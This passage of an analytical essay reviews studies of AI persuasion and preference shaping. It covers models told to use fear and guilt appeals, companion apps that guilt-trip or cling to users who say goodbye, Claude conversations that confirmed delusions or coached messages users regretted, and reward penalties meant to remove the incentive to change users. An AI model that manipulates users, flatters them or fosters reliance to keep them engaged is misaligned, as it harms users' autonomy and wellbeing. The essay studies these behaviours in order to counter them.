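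To estimate process harm, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model look for eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. The experiment included no conversations with a model that had no covert goal, so 8.8% can't be taken as the rate at which Gemini manipulates people when left alone.

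Instructing the model to use the tactics didn't consistently make it more persuasive. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In the investment task, both versions were also better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to stake their bonus, but the instructed tactics improved only one of these results. The model did worst on supplements, where the version without tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen the view a person already leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model duller on health, and participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful on this subject.

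Some tactics may backfire. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned some group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. But these are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The measure of outcome harm has a more basic weakness. The researchers had the model argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others, and did the same with the cautious and the risky investment. If moving people towards an option harms them, moving them away from it presumably doesn't. So a change of belief in this experiment shows that the model persuaded someone, but not whether the person was worse off. Akbulut and colleagues partly accept this, since they call the measure "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy. They also note that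 ethics rules forbid experimenters from causing real harm.

Participants in India usually differed from those in the other two countries in how often they changed their beliefs or took the actions offered. These comparisons pooled the different versions of the experiment, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from American volunteers holds everywhere.

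The PUPPET data show the same gap between tactics and results in another way. Shen and colleagues used four existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion in text to score all 1,035 conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant relationship with how far a person's belief moved. The exception, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models asked to predict a participant's final rating from the conversation did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still wrong by about 15 points on average.

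Shen and colleagues are right that the detectors are still useful despite this. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reasoning, a failed guilt trip is still an attempt at manipulation and worth detecting. But a company that searched its assistant's replies for guilt trips and found none would learn little about whether the assistant was changing its users. The finding also gives some reason to think that DISARM's general warning helped people more than its labels on particular tactics.

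### Farewells on companion apps

Unlike these experiments, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied commercial products as customers encounter them. The products were companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. The study examined what happens when the user says goodbye, which signals to the app that the user is about to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

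The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular companion apps. The users were simulated, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". GPT-4o wrote four messages to the companion, and then the researchers sent a standard goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

On five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed that it would suffer if the user left, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding on to the user. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' mental health, used none of these tactics.

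The researchers didn't instruct the companions to reply this way, but we don't know whether anyone else did. A company might have told its companions to keep people talking, or trained them on data that rewarded this. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the apps earn more when people stay longer, and they suggest that Flourish behaves differently because its makers designed it for wellness instead of retention. The cause could also be more innocent, since users write many of the characters on Character.ai themselves, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye whether or not it makes the company any money. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, because that would require something like the test for functional intent, such as checking whether the clinging disappears when it stops keeping people on the app.

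To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. All five tactics increased both numbers. The most effective was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

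The extra messages were associated with curiosity after the hint and with anger after all five tactics, but not with enjoyment or guilt. This is useful evidence about whether the tactics bypassed users' reasoning. A hint that there is more to say can be a good reason to stay if it is true, but the chatbot sent the same hint to everyone in that group, whatever they had talked about, so it enticed them to stay without giving them any information.

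The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many of these people were only being polite, and some may have had no particular wish to leave, since the experiment required everyone to say goodbye. Their replies therefore don't show that they were acting on a desire they didn't want to be moved by.

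A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Its effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on a relationship, at least on this timescale. This differs from the influence in Nadia's case, which depends on repetition.

In a last experiment, on whether such tactics put customers off, 1,137 people read an exchange from a fictional app. When the chatbot claimed to grab the user's arm, their average intention to stop using such an app was 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell. After the hint, the tactic that held people longest, it was 43, which is not significantly different from the neutral farewell. People still rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. This is a counterexample to the idea that manipulation must be hidden, since readers recognised it and mostly didn't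 mind.

### Real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of an ordinary assistant that nobody had told to steer people. It used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which is why they had the data and also a reason for some caution.

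Sharma and colleagues study three kinds of "disempowerment". They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values, meaning her lasting principles rather than her passing preferences. This is closer to Frankfurt's concerns than anything in the experiments, because they examine whether people act in ways they themselves endorse.

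A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could disempower the user. If a user asks Claude whether she is a good person and accepts the answer, the conversation has this potential whether or not the answer fits her own values. The researchers point out that a visit to the doctor also has this potential by the same standard.

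Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as Claude confirming a delusion or making something up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them after hearing only one side.

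Another Claude model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, so calling a moderate case mild would count as agreement. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

In most of these conversations, users asked for what the assistant gave them, such as an opinion on whether they were in the wrong, what to write, or whether someone loved them, and they seldom argued with the reply. As with the simulated therapy users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, this doesn't show that the assistant created their desire for such answers. When false beliefs were at stake, the problem usually got worse during a conversation, but when people left moral judgements or decisions to the assistant, it mostly didn't change. Testing whether a user's desire for reassurance grows would require following the same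 person across conversations, which the researchers couldn't do.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This is direct evidence from real users of the incentive assumed in the calculation about Nadia. However, we can't know how the same people would have rated a more candid reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

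The results for regret are more mixed. Some conversations showed signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or writing that they regretted following Claude's advice. Ratings were again above average when users had come to believe something false, and most of these users went on believing it. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs.

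The low ratings are weak evidence that people dislike being led to act against their values, because the raters often recognised such cases by the user's regret. Someone who tells an assistant "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press the thumbs-up button, so low ratings are almost guaranteed. The study does establish that some users are led to act against their values and regret it. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it at once. Some said that the message "wasn't me".

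In the main sample, signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because users who regret a message days after sending it have no particular reason to tell Claude, and nobody contacted users later to ask.

Sharma and colleagues partly tested whether high ratings for such conversations make the next model worse. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and picked out the replies that scored highest on a reward model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection left the share of disempowering replies about the same. The reward model therefore pushed Claude neither towards such replies, as raw ratings might have, nor away from them. The GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI had added a reward based directly on users' ratings,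 shows why the difference between such a reward model and raw ratings matters.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed, more vulnerable people started to rate conversations, or users became more willing to confide in Claude.

A benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers, is a cheaper way to study what assistants do uninstructed. Sharma and colleagues mention HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025. It assesses how often assistants' behaviour supports human agency, and part of it concerns the manipulation of users' values. Developers can run such a test before any user sees the model. But the test involves no real users whose values could change, and Akbulut and colleagues object to benchmarks in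 general on the grounds that whether manipulation succeeds depends on the person as well as the model. A good score therefore doesn't show that users' values are safe from manipulation by the assistant, though a poor score is still a reason to worry.

### Beliefs, single choices and lasting preferences

Preference shaping, as defined at the start, is a *lasting* change in what someone wants. The studies with human participants or users measured the following:

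| Study | What it measured in people | When the last measurement took place | Criteria it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings of options in imaginary scenarios | After the conversation | Covertness, harm |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs, planned choices, petitions, use of a bonus | In the same session | Bypassed reasoning, harm |
| Shen and colleagues | Agreement with a statement | Right after the conversation | Covertness |
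| De Freitas and colleagues | Time and messages after a goodbye | Within about ten minutes of the goodbye | Bypassed reasoning |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of false belief, action and regret | In the same conversation | Harm, endorsement |

In the first three studies, the researchers gave the system its aim in their instructions, so these studies can't show whether a system would form such an aim without them. The other two studied real products, but only through the products' replies. None of the five followed anyone for even a week. Shen and colleagues say they don't know whether the changes they recorded lasted for hours, days or weeks.

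Two of the studies use the word "preference", but people can change their ratings without changing their tastes. Suppose someone in the supplement task prefers the gentler of two sleeping aids, reads in the model's reply that it rarely works, and moves the slider towards the stronger one. She still wants to sleep well and avoid feeling groggy, so only her belief about the gentler aid has changed, as with the holidaymaker and the hurricane.

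At the end of their experiments, Sabour and colleagues told participants about the deception and explained which option was best in each scenario. Asking participants to rate the options again at that point could have helped show whether the agent had changed their beliefs or what they wanted. If they returned to their original choice, the agent had probably changed only their beliefs. If they still preferred the harmful option, it might have changed what they wanted, although some people also stick to a false belief after being corrected.

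Changes in belief can last. Shen and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect persisted after the conversations ended. But this doesn't show whether changes in desire last in the same way. A belief in a conspiracy can survive for months without reinforcement, whereas someone who has developed a taste for reassurance might lose it after two weeks without the assistant, or might go back to the assistant every evening.

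A 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, described by Sharma and colleagues, comes closer to Nadia's case. It looked at real conflicts between people and found that talking to a sycophantic AI made them less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. One might fear the same effect for Nadia and her sister. Willingness to make up is closer to a desire than agreement with a statement is, but a drop in it could still rest on a belief that the other person is to blame. Sharma and colleagues also mention two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit for psychological health or well-being. Those trials lasted longer than the experiments, but well-being is different from preference, and a person's desires can change completely without her feeling any better or worse.

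Williams and colleagues showed that feedback can teach a model to exploit the weaknesses of simulated users, and the experiments with hidden aims show that a model can sway real people within minutes. It is reasonable to infer from these findings that an assistant trained on approval gives its users new and lasting desires, but none of these studies has observed this.

None of them measured second-order volitions either, because no researcher asked participants which of their desires they wanted to act on. The repeated goodbyes on companion apps come close, but "I'm leaving now" expresses an ordinary intention, not a view about one's own desires. The regret in the Claude conversations is better evidence, because a person who says that a message she sent wasn't her, or that she should have listened to her own intuition, is disowning what moved her to send it, which is what the volition test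 is meant to detect.

However, expressed regret is a narrow measure. If Nadia used Claude and had regrets, she would be counted only if she told Claude about them before the conversation ended. If she were content, she might well press the thumbs-up button, adding to the ratings that make such conversations look better than average.

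## Designs meant to respect what users want to want

Thumbs-up ratings don't show whether users are glad of how they have changed. A company could collect better information about what users want to want, or build a system that gains less by changing users. Most proposals for doing either concern recommender systems, but one can work out how they would apply to an assistant.

### Asking users first

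Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask whether she was comfortable with the change before showing her the item. They compare this to film classification, which tells viewers enough about a film that they can avoid it if it would affect them in a way they don't want.

Some of the answers would be meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on so many dishes. Other answers would concern the future. Franklin and colleagues add "preference-change preferences", which concern how a preference comes about. Nadia might be happy to become more forgiving after a long talk with her aunt, but object if an app had produced the same change by slipping stories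 about reconciliation into its answers.

Asking allows welcome changes. A recommender that never suggested mushrooms would suit the researcher's present dislike but frustrate the wish to lose it. Asking also makes the influence less hidden. Suppose the assistant had told Nadia in January that a few months of its replies might leave her wanting more reassurance and less advice, and had asked whether she minded. Regretful Nadia would probably have objected, and contented Nadia would at least have known what she was agreeing to.

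But the company could ask this only if it could predict the change, and in Nadia's case nobody knew about the effect until the analyst's report in May. By then the assistant might have influenced her answer. Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and so get permission to change their preferences. They don't know how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A new burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. This is some comfort about a single conversation, but ninety evenings of sympathy might change meta-preferences too.

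Training could make the problem worse. If the company may use the profitable kind of reply only with users who agree to it, any wording that gets more people to agree will raise the reward. The assistant might then learn to ask for consent the way many cookie notices do, by steering people toward "accept all". It would be safer to fix the wording in advance and leave users' answers out of the reward. Asking only once, at the start, would protect the answer from the assistant's influence, but it would also hold Nadia to aims she might outgrow, which is Lang's Anchoring Problem.

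Even an honest answer may not settle what the system should do. Franklin and colleagues point out that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes she liked opera doesn't want to be given only opera for a year. They also question the common idea that people's true preferences are those they would have if calm, well informed and under no pressure. Some people feel most themselves at emotional moments, so treating their calm preferences as the true ones already relies on a meta-preference. If on calm afternoons Nadia wants to ring her sister, but at nine in the evening she wants comfort, the company can't assume that the afternoon answer is the real one and would have to ask her which she trusts.

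Ashton and Franklin's paper is a short conceptual argument, and they didn't test the proposal on an assistant or a recommender.

### Helping people find out what they want

Asking a user what she wants to want doesn't help much if she has never thought about her own desires. Brown thinks recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires but could also help people form them. To do so, recommenders would need to give people more control over what they see and better explanations of why they see it.

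The controls he discusses include occasional surveys, feeds run by outside organisations such as a group of universities, and recommenders that people could instruct in ordinary language. The explanations would have to be specific. Telling Farah that "users like you" read conservative posts would be useless unless she also learned whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood.

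Letting users choose what they see can limit what they learn about themselves. If Ellie House had told Spotify exactly what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have come across the playlist that made her think about her sexuality. Brown suggests that when a platform asks users what they want, it also tell them about patterns it has detected in their behavior. For example, it could tell someone that she often reads posts popular with a certain group and ask whether she would like more of them.

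An assistant could do something similar for the Nadia who has no view about her evenings. It might tell her that most of her questions in January were about how to make peace and that most are now about whether she was right, then ask whether this is how she wants to use it. She could check the claim against her own conversations and decide for herself.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to this use of algorithms because he thinks people who rely on an algorithm to learn what is in their minds give up responsibility for making up their own minds. His example is an Amazon wristband that estimated its wearer's mood from her tone of voice. It would be strange to announce that you were angry on the basis of your wristband's reading. Brown replies that House didn't defer to anything, because the recommendations raised a question and she answered it.

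This is a good reply for playlists, which contain no claims about the listener. An assistant can make claims about its user, and some users would probably believe them. So I think it should report what the user has done, such as how often she has asked each kind of question, and leave out any theory of what she is like.

Brown's proposal concerns social media, and he reports no experiment with it. He cites research in which many users saw no point in the controls that platforms already offer, but he notes that those controls are much cruder than the ones he proposes.

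### Charging the system for changing people

A company could also try to discourage the change without asking anyone. In the earlier calculation, constant reassurance earned 8.0 over ten evenings and candour earned 6.0, because Nadia's approval of reassurance rose by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose the company now deducts $\lambda$ points for each unit of that rise. Candour does better if

$$8.0 - 0.4\lambda < 6.0$$

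which is true when $\lambda$ is greater than 5. No mixture of the two kinds of reply does better than candour at that point.

However, the right value of $\lambda$ depends on how many evenings the company counts, because the system is penalised only once for changing Nadia but benefits every evening afterwards. Over ninety evenings, reassurance earns 80 and candour earns 54, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 65.

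Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a penalty that avoids this problem. (Carroll also led the later work that breaks manipulation into four components.) They score each recommendation in the ordinary way, by how much it engages the user as she now is, and then add a score for how much it would have engaged her if she had changed only in ways the designers consider safe. The crudest safe option is no change at all. In Nadia's case, the added score would be the approval she would have given each reply in January, which is 0.5 for reassurance and 0.6 for candour. If the added score has weight $\nu$, candour does better over ten evenings when

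$$8.0 + 5.0\nu < 6.0 + 6.0\nu$$

or when $\nu$ is greater than 2. Over ninety evenings $\nu$ has to exceed about 2.9, and it never has to exceed 3, because the added score counts against reassurance every evening.

People also change for reasons of their own, so Carroll and colleagues add another score based on what they call "natural" shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a user would go through if she could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so they use the changes that would happen if the recommender showed her items at random. They estimate these changes with a model trained on records of what users saw and chose. The model predicts how people's preferences would develop under a different recommender, so a company could in principle check a new system before releasing it.

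The researchers tested the method on simulated users because the test required knowing what users really preferred. The simulation represented users' tastes as points on a circle. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. The results below, where higher numbers are better, come from versions trained and scored with full knowledge of the simulated users.

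| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement if tastes had stayed the same | Engagement if tastes had shifted "naturally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement moved most users into one small part of the circle and showed them content that had no value by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this, even when the researchers trained the recommender on their model's predictions instead of the users' true tastes. But engagement fell by about 30%, to below the level achieved by the recommender trained for the next choice. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it substantial.

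The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system benefits from changing its users. Their simulated users' tastes changed only in response to what the users expected to see next, whereas real people's tastes change for many other reasons, including new beliefs about the world. The researchers also use "preference" to mean whatever drives someone's choices at the moment. This definition fits Nadia's wish for comfort at nine o'clock better than her lasting wish to be on good terms with her sister.

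The penalty also applies to welcome changes, which is a more basic difficulty. The Italian films had the same numbers as the reassuring replies, so a penalty large enough to stop the reassurance would also stop the films. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, because it treats every shift outside a short list of safe ones as suspect. Ashton and Franklin think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but they object to using random recommendations to decide which shifts are natural and to leaving out what users think of the change.

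For an assistant, the comparison is even harder to set up, because random replies would make no sense. The company could compare its users with people who don't have the assistant, but some of them would use a competitor's. People's preferences may also change for the worse without the assistant. Nadia might have grown more bitter every month, and the penalty would then count against an assistant that made her more forgiving. A company could waive the penalty for changes that users had asked for in advance, but then it would have to ask them what they want, with all the problems that brings.

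### Taking away the reward for influence

If a system gains nothing from changing users' preferences, the company doesn't need to decide how bad a change would be. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. They regard users' preferences as a good example, since few people would want to write down which preferences a recommender should encourage.

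Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary program pushes him in and takes the short path. Designers could penalise pushing people into rivers, but only if they had thought of it. Their method instead scores each action as if it had no effect on where the person is standing. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the program takes the long path, though it will take the short one if he falls in by accident.

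In the causal diagrams described earlier, they remove the paths that run from the system's action through the delicate part of the world to the reward. For Nadia, this could mean scoring every reassuring reply at 0.5, the approval she would have given it in January, however much she has come to like reassurance since. Reassurance then earns 5.0 over ten evenings and candour earns 6.0, and nobody has to choose a value for $\lambda$. This score replaces the ordinary one, whereas Carroll and colleagues add a score of this kind to it.

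But an assistant scored by January's tastes can't adapt if Nadia changes for her own reasons, such as needing comfort more than advice after her mother dies. The company could let the assistant respond to her current tastes but give it no credit for changing them, just as the program may take the short path once the man has fallen in. Even so, as with training on one evening's rating at a time, two reassuring replies given by chance would be enough to make Nadia's approval start rising. She would end up just as fond of reassurance, even though the system was never rewarded for changing her.

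Farquhar and colleagues found the same kind of side effect in a simulation with ten types of user and ten topics, where users became more interested in whatever topic they saw. Recommenders learned to predict clicks, and copies of the best-scoring ones regularly replaced the worst. When the researchers removed from these scores any benefit a recommender gained by changing users, users' tastes drifted more slowly and accuracy hardly suffered. Their tastes still drifted because showing users what they liked made them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift, which is another reason to doubt that they show how people would change if left alone.

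The simulation also tested David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike's proposal for hiding the incentive from the system, which is to keep moving recommenders to new groups of users so that none of them benefits much from the changes it has caused. This slowed the drift at first, but by the end of training the recommenders were more accurate and users had drifted further than without it. Training a system only on the next choice also hides the incentive, but in Carroll and colleagues' simulation a recommender trained this way still pushed users towards the same part of the circle, though less strongly.

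So removing the incentive is enough only if accidental influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition "stability" and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but withstands clumsy handling. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many directions. Nadia's taste for reassurance is probably less stable, since she talks to the same agreeable assistant every evening.

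On one theory, an assistant manipulates Nadia only if the change in her explains its behaviour. The assistant would therefore no longer count as manipulating her if training stopped favouring replies for changing her. But if Nadia regretted the change, she would regret it just as much. Ashton and Franklin similarly object that causal analysis alone can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

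The method is also difficult to apply outside a simulation. Someone has to draw the causal diagram, measure people's states of mind and decide which of those states are delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show how much of an action's benefit came through a change in the user, so designers need further assumptions or a simulation they trust. Farquhar and colleagues' tests used only simulated environments.

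### Written rules for Claude and ChatGPT

AI companies have also written rules for how their assistants should treat people, and these rules apply to assistants already in use. Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude on 21 January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on how its general-purpose models should behave.

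In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people, or to encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, for example, but if she has said that she wants to improve, Claude should take this into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic says people recognise manipulation, flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

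This is close to the volition test, but it depends on what people would endorse on reflection rather than what they endorse now. Anthropic also appeals to people's interests and long-term wellbeing, which is a separate standard. The two standards lead to the same conclusion about regretful Nadia but may lead to different conclusions about contented Nadia, who endorses her reliance even if it is bad for her. The advice about emotional support suggests that Claude should comfort her and take an interest in her friends. That would at least work against her habit of asking the assistant before she asks them.

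OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it combines background values with explicit rules, and the company has revised it substantially since the first version in 2024. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among that version's defaults. Taken literally, this rule adopts the criterion of intention, so an assistant that made Nadia want reassurance without trying to would not break it. The rule also seems to be about opinions, and she could come to want something new without changing any of her opinions.

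*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, records that a later version told the assistant not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views. That rule is about helping one person manipulate others, so it wouldn't apply to Nadia either. The closest rule to her case is for teenagers. *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*, by techyes, reports that OpenAI added an instruction to encourage offline relationships. This instruction concerns dependence, and an assistant could break it without any intent and without the teenager minding. OpenAI keeps revising the document, so these rules don't reliably show its current wording or whether it now has a general standard like Anthropic's.

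The two companies also differ in how far they rely on explicit rules. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement. It worries that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. But Anthropic admits that clear rules make violations easier to identify. An outsider could easily check whether an assistant had mentioned a helpline, but not whether it had correctly judged what Nadia would endorse on reflection.

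The assistant would find this hard too. It can't tell that she used to ask for advice if it sees only tonight's conversation. Even if it remembers all ninety, it has to guess what she would think of them, and she may have no settled view. The rest of its training may also reward behavior that conflicts with the rules. OpenAI had published a Model Spec before it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a written document was not enough to prevent the problem. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and promises to be open about the differences.

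These rules are in use, but that doesn't show that they work. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations can't show whether the new constitution reduced unhealthy reliance, because the conversations took place in December 2025, the month before Anthropic published the constitution. Anthropic could repeat the analysis on newer conversations, but the models will have changed in other ways too. A better test would be to train two versions of the same model, with and without the passages on engagement and reliance, and use the survey based on the volition test to compare their users.
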